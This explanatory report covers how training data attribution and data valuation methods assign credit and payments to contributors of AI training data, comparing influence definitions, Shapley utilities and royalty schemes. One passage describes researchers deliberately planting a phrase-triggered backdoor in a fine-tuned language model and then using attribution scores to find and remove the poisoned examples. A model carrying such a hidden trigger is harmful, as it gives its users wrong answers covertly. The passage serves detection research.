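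Instead of fixing chance, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make it part of what they measure. Training the same network many times gives a distribution of outputs, and a text's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, considers three measures of that difference:

- Mean influence is the difference between the average outputs.
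- Variance influence is the increase in the variance of the outputs when the text is removed.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

Influence on a model's average output and Wasserstein influence can rank data differently. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to fit a curve, removing one data point shifted the average output the most. Removing another point had a modest effect on the average but made the output vary much more from run to run, and this point had the largest Wasserstein influence. A developer might reasonably pay for a text that makes training more predictable. But Wasserstein influence is never negative, so a harmful text could score as highly as a useful one.

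They also predicted how the outputs of a small network that estimates concrete strength would be distributed after part of its training data was removed. The predictions were closer to the results of retraining than the original model's outputs were. This supports the approach for small networks, but estimating whole distributions for a large language model would be much more demanding than estimating one score.

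### Whole catalogues

A developer who pays publishers may need an accurate score only for each catalogue as a whole, not for each text, and a catalogue's total effect should be easier to distinguish from chance. In the GPT-2 example, the combined effect of 21 typical chunks would match the noise of one run if their effects all had the same direction. If the effects varied independently, it would take about 450 chunks, nearly a tenth of the data. A real catalogue probably falls between these two cases, so a large newspaper group has a much better chance of a meaningful score than a blogger.

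Adding up scores also cancels random errors, but it doesn't cancel errors that affect a whole catalogue in the same way. In an example from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods, including TRAK and EKFAC, could find the documents that taught the model each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 percent of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent, and EKFAC's result fell from 70 to 45 percent.

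This test measures retrieval rather than the effect of removing data. If 50 documents state a fact, deleting one has little effect, so a low score for each may be a correct prediction. But if one publisher owns all 50, removing its catalogue would remove the fact from the training data, and the sum of 50 low scores would understate that loss.

Part of the problem is that a text's gradient shrinks once the model has learned it, because the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token. The researchers removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a plain gradient comparison found 100 percent of the correct documents in one setting, up from 1 percent. Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a separate test that did involve retraining. Counting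 only ten tokens helps find sources, but the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of removing the document.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a group's total score can be near zero because its members have many weak effects or because strong effects cancel. In their experiments on small non-language models, the estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more. They measured accuracy against the response function of Bae and colleagues, so the errors relative to retraining may be larger. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that individual scores do not capture all joint effects, so removing one catalogue could have a different effect from removing another with the same scores.

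The effect of removing a larger catalogue is easier to distinguish from chance, but a larger removal also moves the model further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate. If there are only a few large publishers, a developer could instead retrain a smaller model without each catalogue in turn, although the results might not hold for the full-sized model.

### Results on language models

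Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson* by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times on different subsets. MAGIC reached a rank correlation of 0.98. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and approximates each, reached 0.39, while EKFAC reached 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.46 for EKFAC on a similar task by averaging scores from ten models and outcomes from five runs per subset, so figures from differently designed tests are not directly comparable.

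| Work | Language model | Fine-tuning data removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters | Random 1 percent | Rank correlation 0.995 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, 2 billion | Random 1 percent | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Quirke and colleagues | 7 billion | Top-scoring 10 percent of tokens | Loss rose by 0.062, against 0.003 for random removal |

All three results come from exact, MAGIC-type scores. On Gemma-2B, the older methods did no better than random guessing. The test on the 7-billion-parameter model measured its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The result shows that the scores identified tokens that mattered, but a single comparison gives little evidence about whether each token's share was right.

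The obstacle to using MAGIC is its cost, because each output needs a separate pass through training that costs three to five times as much as training the model. For Olmo 3, that would be $8 million to $14 million per output. Chen and colleagues reduce the cost by combining many outputs in each pass. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, the rank correlation on their small language model was 0.55, and with 50 passes it was 0.39.

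Chen and colleagues also found that the best method for ranking scores was not the best for estimating their size. With 100 passes, the method with the highest rank correlation, 0.55, had errors 73 percent as large as the scores. Another method had errors of 53 percent but a rank correlation of only 0.43. This second method concentrates on outputs with large scores, which is probably preferable when dividing money, and they suggest using it for data valuation.

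There is much less evidence on pre-training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* mainly relies on the same substitute for retraining as Chang and colleagues, a little extra training on the top-scoring texts. The researchers checked this substitute by retraining from scratch, but only for four outputs and with at most 0.6 percent of the training texts removed. The scores described earlier for language models of 52, 70 and 110 billion parameters were not checked by retraining at those sizes. None of the tests described here involved repeatedly retraining a multi-billion-parameter model from the start of pre-training, the stage that used most of the unpaid text.

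## How the definition of influence changes who is paid

Two people can calculate different payments from the same data and model if they define influence differently. This would be true even if retraining were free and a developer could directly measure the effect of removing any text, which would eliminate most of the errors described so far.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li et al.) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from measurement error. If two methods measure the same behaviour, make the same change to the data and assume the same retraining, but still disagree, at least one is inaccurate. If they differ on any of these choices, both can be exactly right and still rank contributors differently.

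### Exact rankings that disagree

Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier of clothing pictures. It is simple enough to have a single best setting of its parameters, so they could calculate influence almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 pictures and, for each of 1,000 test pictures, ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence. They then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings:

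Kendall's tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Two rankings with a tau of 0.4 put 70 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings, which would have a tau of zero.

| Choice | Definitions compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss; lead of the right answer over the best wrong one | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss; raw score of the right answer | 0.41 |
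| Change to the data | Deleting an example; raising its weight very slightly | 0.98 |
| Change to the data | Deleting an example; raising its weight a lot | 0.77 |
| Retraining | One training step; five steps | 0.96 |
| Retraining | One training step; letting the parameters settle again | 0.04 |

The loss and the raw score can disagree because a training picture may raise the model's score for "boot" but raise its score for "sandal" even more. The picture then counts as helpful by the raw score and harmful by the loss. The last row compares the one-step estimate with the estimate corrected for the rest of the training data. In the earlier example, that correction moved half the credit from the travel guide to the atlas. With real pictures, the two estimates produced almost unrelated rankings.

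A small neural network trained on other photographs gave similar results, except that deleting an example and raising its weight, two common ways to define influence, produced unrelated rankings.

### Paying for answers or for explanations

The choice of behaviour also matters for language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions with answers and explanations. In 500 examples they replaced the answer with a wrong one. In another 500 they kept the right answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question. They then searched for the altered examples using four gradient-based methods, measuring influence on several behaviours in turn with each method.

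A perfect search would score 1, and random selection gets about 0.1. The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers when they measured influence on the answer, but no more than 0.13 when they measured influence on the explanation. Measuring influence on the explanation worked better for finding mismatched explanations. A plain gradient comparison scored 0.60 that way, and 0.24 when it measured the right answer's lead over the alternatives.

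Suppose a school chatbot was trained on a publisher's answer keys and a teacher's written explanations. The developer would probably pay the publisher more if it measured influence on final answers, and the teacher more if it measured influence on explanations. Averaging influence over all the tokens in a response would probably also favor the teacher, because an explanation contains many more tokens than an answer.

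In another test, the researchers taught the model to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn scored 0.87 at finding the responsible examples when it measured influence on the wrong answer's raw score. After the researchers removed the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest, the phrase triggered the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, down from 81 percent. But when they measured influence on other prompts or target answers, no combination of method and behaviour scored above 0.31. The choice of which outputs to examine mattered at least as much as the choice of method. These tests measure how well scores find planted examples, which is easier than dividing money among thousands of ordinary ones.

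### Equally defensible utility functions

Diehl and Wilson found the same problem in Shapley values and other semivalues. A developer must choose several details of the utility function that don't affect the model it trains but can greatly change who is paid.

One choice is how to value very small groups of records. The Shapley value gives groups of one as much total weight as groups of a thousand, so computing it requires a utility even for models trained on so few records that nobody would build them. Diehl and Wilson describe an analyst who fits a formula with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the usual method has no unique solution. The analyst could reasonably use a modified method for these small groups or assign them a value of zero. One data valuation package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default, regardless of the task.

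The developer also has to choose a scale. Squared error and its square root always rank two models in the same order, but they give different values for how much better one is than the other.

Finally, the developer has to weigh different kinds of mistake. Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positive rate − (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × false positive rate

A medical test's true positive rate is the share of sick people it identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags as sick. The two rates have equal weight when *p* is 0.5, but the false positive rate counts one and a half times as much as the true positive rate when *p* is 0.6. Reasonable doctors could disagree about which value of *p* is right.

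Diehl and Wilson varied these details one at a time for simple models trained on small public datasets. On a credit dataset, they changed only how large a group had to be before it counted as having trained a model, and this threshold never exceeded a tenth of the data. The median person's Shapley payout could move by about five times the average payout, and some people's could move by 15 times the average. If a developer counted negative values as zero, as Wang and colleagues suggest for royalties, the swings would probably be smaller.

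Banzhaf rankings barely changed with the treatment of small groups, which have little weight in that rule. Banzhaf and Shapley rankings were about equally sensitive to the scale and to how mistakes were weighed. Small groups should also cause less trouble in a scheme with a dozen large publishers, since one publisher's archive might be enough to train a usable model.

Two standard measures of performance can also rank contributors differently. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with the F1 score, which ignores correctly identified negative cases. Across eight small datasets, Kendall's tau between the two Shapley rankings ranged from 0.95 to −0.47. The negative figure, again for data about credit, means that the two measures put most pairs of records in opposite orders. Banzhaf rankings usually changed less,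 with a tau of 0.87 on the same data, but on one dataset they changed more than the Shapley rankings.

### The same models on another scale

The earlier example of three contributors shows how changing the scale of the scores changes the payments. A and B hold identical material worth 60, and C's material adds 40 to any group, so payments based on the Shapley value are 30, 30 and 40. If the developer squares every group's score and divides by 100, scores of 40, 60 and 100 become 16, 36 and 100, and the better model still has the higher score.

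C now adds 16 when it joins first and 64 when it joins after A or B. It joins first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is (16 + 64 + 64)/3 = 48. A and B receive 26 each.

A different scale can change who earns the most. Suppose the developer decides that a model scoring 60 is nearly good enough to sell, and changes the 60 to 90 while leaving 40 and 100 unchanged. C then adds 40 when it joins first and 10 otherwise, so its payment falls to 20, while A and B receive 40 each.

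| Scores for C alone, A or B alone, and everyone | Shapley payments to A, B, C | Leave-one-out values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 100 | 30, 30, 40 | 0, 0, 40 |
| 16, 36, 100 | 26, 26, 48 | 0, 0, 64 |
| 40, 90, 100 | 40, 40, 20 | 0, 0, 10 |

Royalties for generated text also depend on the scale. In the earlier example of two novelists, X got 83 cents of each dollar and Y got 17 when the developer measured influence by the logarithm of the paragraph's probability. If the developer used the probability itself, X's work would add 3 chances in a million if it joined the training data first and 7 if it joined second. Y's would add 0 if first and 4 if second. The averages are 5 for X and 2 for Y, so X would get 71 cents and Y 29.

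### Choosing a definition to favour someone

A biased valuer can use this freedom to reward preferred contributors. In the example, a valuer who wanted to help C could square the scores, and one who wanted to help A and B could argue that a score of 60 is nearly good enough. Both could defend their choice, and neither would have to change the data or the model, unlike a developer who shifts payments through training.

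Diehl and Wilson show that searching for a favourable definition takes little extra computation. A valuer who has already scored models for the groups can store the average scores for each group size, then recalculate everyone's value for every small-group threshold without training more models.

Searching over the weight given to false positives is even simpler. Because semivalues are linear, a group's total value changes linearly with that weight, so the best choice for the group is always at one end of the acceptable range. Diehl and Wilson prove that a valuer who estimates values by sampling can still use such searches to find, with high probability, a definition close to the most favourable one.

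An honest valuer could use the same search to help contributors, by finding and publishing the highest and lowest payments each person would receive across all acceptable definitions.

### The test questions

A utility function also needs a test set, and the contents of that test set affect who earns money. If a developer tests its model mostly on medical questions, medical publishers will look more valuable than legal ones. The measured value of training data can shift even when the test set's subject stays the same. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) showed this by adding random noise to test data, as a company might do to protect privacy, while leaving the training data and the model unchanged.

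The experiment used a classifier that categorises each new case by its five nearest training examples, because exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for it. Noise moves a test case slightly, so different training examples become its nearest neighbours and get the credit. With more noise, the values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive.

In a simple version with two test cases, the number of training examples with positive values fell by about 700 when both cases lay well inside their categories, and by about 500 or 300 when at least one lay near the boundary between categories. If every value shrank by the same proportion, each contributor's share of a fixed payment pool would stay the same. But under a rule that counts negative values as zero, a contributor whose value drops from positive to negative would lose the whole payment.

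Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of values and share of positive ones. It worked well on six real datasets, but it takes both targets from the noise-free test set. A developer who still had that test set could use it directly, so the correction would be most useful to an outsider who received only the noisy version and a few summary figures.

### Preparing the data

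Routine data cleaning before training can change payments. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, took nine tables of data, deleted some of the entries and handled the gaps with 12 common methods, ranging from discarding incomplete rows to predicting the missing entries from the remaining ones. They then calculated the data's leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values for simple classifiers.

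Values changed even for records that were complete from the start. In data from a survey on contraception, the Shapley rankings after two different repairs had a Kendall's tau of only 0.32, meaning about a third of pairs switched order. One of the repairs was drastic, discarding whole columns of the table, and milder choices may well agree better. Developers of language models make comparable decisions when they filter web pages and remove duplicates, but this study did not cover those decisions.

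People who contribute rare kinds of data could also be consistently underpaid. One dataset recorded whether climate simulations had crashed, and 91 percent had not. Both Shapley estimates that Naggita and LaChance tested gave lower values to the crashes. In the contraception survey, records of women with many children were less common and also often received lower values. Influence functions tend to favour rare material, as the atlas example showed, but here the utility was accuracy on a test set in which these cases were also rare. A developer that cared about crashes could give them more weight, and would then pay more for examples of them.

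Naggita and LaChance conclude that these values are unsuitable as prices, at least when used naively. Sellers can't predict how a small technical choice will affect their income, and a buyer who controls those choices can push prices down. Sellers also have to hand over their data before they learn what it will earn. Naggita and LaChance suggest setting prices in advance, independently of any learning algorithm or performance measure. Such prices would be more predictable, but they would no longer reward the data's actual influence. The objection about handing over data first hardly applies to text that developers have already scraped.

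### Credit for data that led to other data

Suppose a model turns a chemistry textbook into 10,000 exercises, and a developer trains a new model only on the exercises. If influence means the effect of removing a work from the training set, the textbook's author earns nothing, because the textbook was never in the set. If it means the effect of the work never having existed, the author could claim the full value of the exercises, because they were made from the textbook. The company that ran the first model could also claim their full value, because they also depended on its model.

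*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Shapley value that accounts for the order in which data was produced. Anything made from original data earns only the value it adds. Contributors at the same stage still split that stage's value by the ordinary Shapley rule. If someone adds an exact copy of everybody's data, the ordinary Shapley value gives the copies half of the total. Under the ordered rule, the copies earn nothing, provided they add nothing to the originals. This would stop D, the newcomer who scraped and registered A's material, from being paid for the copy, as long as records showed that A's version came first.

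The ordered rule can also set payments for services. Suppose a dataset is worth 80, and a firm raises its value to 100 by correcting its labels. The firm's work is worthless without the data, so the ordinary Shapley value gives the data's owner 90 and the firm 10. The ordered rule gives the owner 80 and the firm 20.

However, following the order of production can lead to different payments for identical data. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, two contributors supply identical data, and the developer trains on one set after the other. The earlier set adds 5 units and the later one adds 1, so the contributors receive 5 and 1 under the ordered rule. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each would receive 3 if either set could have added 5 on its own. The ordered payments reflect what happened in that training run, but the developer chose the order, and the later contributor did nothing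 to deserve less.

The rule also doesn't share a training item's credit with the work it was based on. If the chemistry textbook were in the training set, its author would be credited for what the textbook added directly, but whoever made the exercises would get all the credit for what the exercises added. Giving the textbook's author some of that credit would require records of where each exercise came from. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic Japanese speech, points out that two identical training items can have different sources and different legal rights. No method that uses only the training data and the finished model could tell them apart.

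Identifying the source of a text after it has been generated is unreliable. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified with 98.7 percent accuracy which model had generated passages about financial risk, but accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and to 29.0 percent after rewriting in another style. Finding the human authors whose work the model drew on would presumably be harder.

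In some kinds of post-training, a model learns from the rewards given to answers it writes, so an early example also affects which answers it later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes between replaying the later data unchanged and letting the altered model collect new data. An example that looks harmful in a replay can be helpful when the model collects new data.

The paper illustrates this with a learner that chooses between two options. The learner tries the worse one, gets no reward and switches to the better one. In a replay, giving this first experience less weight seems to improve the final result, because the learner still receives the later data from the better option. But if the learner has to collect that data itself, giving the experience less weight makes it explore less efficiently and end up worse. The experience would therefore earn money only under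 the definition that counts its effect on which data the learner collects later.

In general, even the results of every possible replay are not enough to predict what would happen with newly collected data, so a developer's training logs may not be enough to settle such a payment. The difference between the replayed and newly collected results is small when the learning rate is low and the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option. Under those conditions, halving the learning rate cuts the difference to about a quarter. These results are mathematical, and this work includes no measurement of the difference for a large language model. The problem does not affect web text scraped before training, since that text stays the same however the model turns out.

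### Agreeing on a definition

One solution is for developers and contributors to agree on the definition. Diehl and Wilson argue that the Shapley axioms make a payment fair only if the people concerned accept how the developer defines and scores the alternatives. Developers and contributors have more reason to choose a definition they would all consider fair if they agree before anyone has calculated a value. Once A, B and C know the payments in the table, C will argue for squared scores and A and B will oppose them.

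Measuring utility in money would determine which scale to use. If a model with a score of 60 would earn $36 and one with a score of 100 would earn $100, the squared scores are the correct scale because they are proportional to revenue. Diehl and Wilson see promise in this approach, but the developer would have to estimate the revenue of models that it never built or sold, and those estimates would be open to dispute.

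Leave-one-out avoids several of these problems. It needs no utility for small groups, and its ranking stays the same under any change of scale that keeps better models ahead of worse ones. But as the table shows, C's leave-one-out value can still be 64, 40 or 10, a limitation Diehl and Wilson recognise. A and B still receive nothing.

The ranking of sources is independent of the scale only for one output or one overall test score at a time. Suppose a recipe raises the probability of one answer from 1 to 2 percent, and a phrasebook raises the probability of a different answer from 50 to 60 percent. The phrasebook contributed ten times as much as the recipe when measured in probability, but only 0.18 compared with the recipe's 0.69 when measured in natural logarithms. A developer that adds up contributions over many answers therefore has to choose a scale. Leave-one-out rankings also depend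 on how the developer prepares the data, and they were among the less stable rankings in Naggita and LaChance's tests.

Tamine and colleagues offer a way to check how much the weights matter when people disagree about how to weigh two goals. Suppose contributor X is worth 6 for making a chatbot helpful and 1 for making it safe, while Y is worth 3 for each. X ranks higher if helpfulness has more than 40 percent of the weight, and Y ranks higher if it has less. Their measure is how far the weights have to move, on average, before a chosen number of pairs of contributors swap ranks. Once the developer has calculated the contributors' values for each goal, calculating this measure requires no further training.

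Publishing the definition would let contributors see which choices determined their pay. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard document for this, the DValCard. It has six parts:

- an introduction
- a flowchart showing when the valuation took place
- a description of the data and how the developer prepared it
- the valuation method, including the learning algorithm, performance measure and test data
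- the resulting values
- an ethical statement with recommendations

In their sample card for a set of handwritten digits, Naggita and LaChance report that keeping only the highest-valued data reduced accuracy, and they advise against using the values for that purpose. Companies may be less willing to publish such unfavourable results, and Naggita and LaChance acknowledge that the standard could be difficult to enforce.

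Diehl and Wilson add that transparency may not be enough if the developer can still choose any utility function. They suggest recording how the developer chose the function, having the affected parties agree on it, or letting regulators in each field limit the choices. For example, a regulator could set one scale and one test set for all news publishers, so that a developer could not choose a different definition for each negotiation.

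## From influence scores to fees and royalties

Even if contributors and a developer agree on how to define influence, they still need to set a price. Most attribution scores estimate a change in loss, which has no obvious value in dollars. For example, in an experiment described below, researchers removed one artist's tracks from the training data of a music generator, and the loss on a generated clip rose by 0.0042 on average.

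### What a score leaves open

A developer who wants to pay by score also needs a payment pool, a rule for negative scores and some link between influence and revenue. If the developer divides a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, the units of the scores don't matter, but the scores can't determine the pool's size.

How a developer treats negative scores can change what publishers with positive scores receive. Suppose three publishers score 5, 3 and −2, and the pool is $600. If the developer counts the negative score as zero, the publishers receive $375, $225 and nothing. If it divides the pool in strict proportion to the scores, the first two receive $500 and $300, and the third owes $200. If it adds 2 to every score so that the lowest becomes zero, the publishers receive $350, $250 and nothing.

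Linking scores to revenue is harder, because a model with a lower loss does not necessarily earn more. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a valuation score might relate to what the data is worth to a buyer. In the simplest, every unit of score adds the same number of dollars. In another, the value jumps at certain thresholds, as it might for a company that wants to climb a public ranking of models.

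Suppose a developer wins a $10,000 contract if its model's loss falls by at least 0.006. One publisher's text lowers the loss by 0.004 and another's by 0.003. Neither reduction is enough alone, but the two together are, so each publisher's text has a Shapley value of $5,000 despite their different scores. None of the experiments below used a real company's revenue to estimate how much a lower loss is worth.

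### Royalties by use

*Computational Copyright* (2023, revised December 2025) starts from revenue instead of pricing a unit of loss, and bases its approach on the music industry. Spotify puts subscription and advertising income into separate pools for each country and divides each pool by share of streams. YouTube has a further step for videos that contain someone else's song. Its Content ID system recognises the song and passes some of the video's revenue to the song's owner.

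A platform that sells AI-generated music could do something similar. It would count how often people use each generated track, then use attribution scores to pass that use back to the training music:

payment for a work = pool × sum, over generated tracks, of (track's share of all use × work's share of the track's influence)

If the pool is $10,000 and a generated track accounts for 2 percent of all plays, the track brings in $200. A song with 5 percent of the influence on that track earns $10 from it.

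The researchers tested the attribution step on two models that generate musical notes rather than sound. They used TRAK and LoGra, which work with shortened gradients, and compared the scores with the results of retraining without various subsets of the music. The rank correlations were between 0.30 and 0.41. Three software measures of musical similarity, which the researchers tried on only one of the models, had correlations of 0.07 or less.

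Payment by resemblance would go to different people than payment by influence. Some training pieces sounded unlike a generated piece but had high influence scores, and removing them made the model noticeably worse at predicting that piece. Others sounded similar but had strongly negative scores. Under payment by influence, their composers would earn nothing from the generated piece, even if listeners might mistake it for their work.

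The platform still has to decide how many works to pay for each generated track and how to divide the money among them. In a simulation with 500 generated pieces and 28,000 training pieces, the researchers paid only the highest-scoring pieces. They tried dividing the money equally, in proportion to the scores, and by rank, with the second piece getting half as much as the first and the third getting a third as much as the first. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person earns almost everything.

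| Training pieces paid for each generated piece | Equal shares | In proportion to score | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Equal shares are practical because they depend only on which pieces score highest, not on the sizes of the scores. Pieces with negative scores also get nothing, as long as enough others have positive ones. But the cutoff is sharp: if the platform pays for 100 pieces, the first and the hundredth each get 1 percent, and the next one gets nothing.

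The simulation is less informative about inequality than it looks. With one payee for each of 500 generated pieces, at most 500 of the 28,000 training pieces can earn anything, whatever the scores are. Drawing ten payees at random for each generated piece would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.85, almost the same as the 0.86 in the table. A real platform would generate millions of tracks, so many of these chance differences would average out. Its payees would also be artists and labels, who each own many pieces.

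### Fairshare and the price of a dataset

Fairshare concerns data that a developer buys before training, such as questions and answers written by paid annotators. It treats the market as a game in which sellers set prices, knowing how buyers will respond.

Each developer chooses the collection of datasets that gives it the largest net gain without exceeding its budget:

net gain = utility of the chosen datasets − sum of their prices

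Utility here is the money value of the improvement in the developer's model, estimated with a data valuation method. Sellers arrive one after another, and each sets the price that maximises

profit = price × number of developers who buy − cost of making the dataset

The most a developer will pay for a new dataset is roughly the smaller of what the dataset would add to the developer's net gain and the developer's remaining budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that the seller's best price always equals one developer's maximum, because the seller could raise any price between two maximums slightly without losing a sale.

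Suppose a set of worked mathematics problems would add $9,000 to the value of one developer's model and $30,000 to the value of another's. The first developer has plenty of money and would pay up to $9,000, but the second has only $5,000 left. The seller's best price is $5,000, because both developers would buy at that price, for a total of $10,000, while only the first would buy at $9,000. The second developer's budget sets this price, so it would stay the same even if a more accurate valuation method showed that the data was worth $40,000 to that developer.

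Developers with bargaining power might insist on paying less. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake in the long run, because underpaid sellers stop coming back. They illustrate the argument with data that is worth 2 to a developer in every period, a budget of 1, and a fair price that is therefore also 1. The developer values each period 5 percent less than the one before. Its total gain is then

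(2 − price) / (1 − 0.95 × chance that the seller returns)

Suppose the chance that the seller returns equals the fraction of the fair price that the developer pays. If the developer pays the full fair price, the seller always returns and the developer's long-run gain is 1/0.05 = 20. If the developer pays 90% of the fair price, the gain falls by more than half, to 1.1/0.145, or about 7.6.

The result depends on how strongly sellers react, which Zhang and colleagues assume rather than measure. They cite research on fairness at work to support the assumption. If sellers had few other ways to earn money, and paying them nothing drove away only 5 percent each period, the developer would gain 20.5 by paying nothing. The argument applies only to people whose future work the developer needs.

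### Fairshare's experiments

To test whether valuation helps buyers, Zhang and colleagues simulated markets for mathematics problems, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning. The buyers were three small language models with between 410 million and about one billion parameters, and each seller owned one training example. The buyers chose examples using one of four values: a constant, a random number, the example's word overlap with 200 sample questions, or the plain inner product of gradients. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 2,000 or 4,000 examples it had bought.

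The models generally improved most when trained on examples chosen by shared words or by gradients. The examples chosen by gradients also cost less on average than those chosen by shared words or at random. Using a constant value was cheapest but produced weaker models. These results support using valuation to choose data, but they are weaker evidence that gradients were needed, since simple word matching also worked well.

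A second simulation followed two developers, one rich and one poor, and ten sellers over 100 periods. Each dataset had at least 300 examples. Zhang and colleagues compared the fair price with a fixed fraction of it, a random price below it, and a flat price equal to 10 percent of the datasets' average utility, which was meant to resemble current practice. Sellers left under every alternative, and trade soon collapsed. The rich developer gained most under fair prices, but the poor one did worse at first because it could not afford much of the data that those prices kept on the market.

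The collapse follows directly from the simulation's rule for sellers, under which a seller paid a tenth of the fair price has a one in ten chance of returning and a one in a hundred chance of returning twice. The datasets' values came from language models, but no real sellers decided whether to stay. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, describes the loss of high-quality sellers as a central problem in today's data markets.

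Fairshare also has a royalty version for developers who are short of cash or unsure how well their model will do. The developer pays a percentage of the value the data eventually produces, and another rule divides this sum among the sellers.

In both versions, everyone sees the valuation scores and treats them as correct. If the scores were noisy, a developer choosing the datasets that look like the best bargains would tend to pick those whose scores are too high, and overpay for them.

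### A fixed fee plus a royalty

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, make the reliability of the scores part of the contract. Two of them also worked on Fairshare. They consider a platform that generates music and licenses whole catalogues, each belonging to an artist or a record label. The contract combines a fixed fee with a royalty:

payment = fee + rate × attributed revenue

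Attributed revenue is the catalogue's measured score multiplied by the platform's revenue over a period such as a month. A royalty makes income less predictable, partly because the score is noisy, and most musicians would rather have a steady income. The value of the contract to a creator is therefore

fee + rate × average attributed revenue − (*α*/2) × rate² × variance of attributed revenue

where *α* is the creator's risk aversion. Doubling the royalty rate quadruples the penalty for risk.

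Informativeness measures how well the score tracks the catalogue's true contribution:

informativeness = covariance of measured and true contribution / variance of measured contribution

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured one. If the slope is 0.5 and a catalogue scores 10 points above its average this month, the best estimate is that its true contribution was 5 points above average. When the error is independent of the true contribution and averages zero, the formula becomes

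informativeness = SNR / (1 + SNR)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the error.

To find a suitable royalty rate, Zhang and colleagues look for a balance between two aims. Payments should rise and fall with true contributions, and creators should not bear too much risk. The benchmark rate maximises

rate × covariance of attributed revenue and true value − (*α*/2) × rate² × variance of attributed revenue

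The first term grows in proportion to the rate and the second with its square, so beyond some point a higher rate does more harm than good. Setting the derivative to zero gives

benchmark royalty rate = informativeness / *α*

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 percent. For a risk aversion of 2, the rates are as follows.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|
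| 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 40% |
| No error | 1 | 50% |

The table reliably shows how quickly the case for royalties weakens as the scores become noisier. Its exact percentages mean less, because the value 2 does not come from any measurement of musicians' attitudes. The percentages also depend on the unit of payment. If the platform counts payments in cents instead of dollars, the same attitude to risk has an *α* a hundred times smaller in the formula for a contract's value, and the benchmark formula would then give a rate a hundred times as high, up to the maximum.

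The derivation also measures contributions as deviations from their average. The royalty would therefore raise a creator's income in months of unusually high influence and lower it in other months, while the fee would provide the average income. High informativeness does not guarantee that the average is fair.

### Why a platform might offer only a fee

The benchmark describes what a platform should do if the platform, an auditor or a regulator wants payments to reflect contributions. Zhang and colleagues show that a platform interested only in profit would choose a fixed fee, even if its influence scores were perfect.

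The reason is that the platform has to compensate creators for risk. Suppose a band would license its catalogue for a certain $1,000 a month. A royalty that averages $1,000 but varies a great deal might be worth only $940 to the band, so the platform would have to add a fee of $60. It would then pay $1,060 on average for music it could have had for $1,000. In general, its expected payment is

value of the creator's best alternative + (*α*/2) × rate² × variance of attributed revenue

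which is lowest when the rate is zero. Better scores remove measurement error from the variance, but the demand for a band's style would still change from month to month.

The best fixed fee in this model just matches what the creator could earn without licensing to the platform, regardless of the catalogue's influence. Zhang and colleagues assume that these outside earnings fall as AI-generated music displaces the creator's own, so the damage a platform does to musicians' other income would lower the fee it has to pay them. A major label whose catalogue the platform can't replace could bargain for more, but an ordinary musician probably couldn't.

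If the platform offered everyone the same contract, the musicians with the best alternatives would leave first, and they may be the ones with the most distinctive styles. If different styles are worth more in combination, losing several of these musicians at once would cost the platform more than the sum of the separate losses.

Royalties could still increase profit if they led creators to produce better music. Zhang and colleagues added effort to the model, using illustrative numbers for three creators, and found that a royalty rate of about 98 percent was best for encouraging effort. The benchmark rates for the same creators were 38 percent or less. Effort rises with the royalty only up to a point, because a creator who works harder also has more income at risk.

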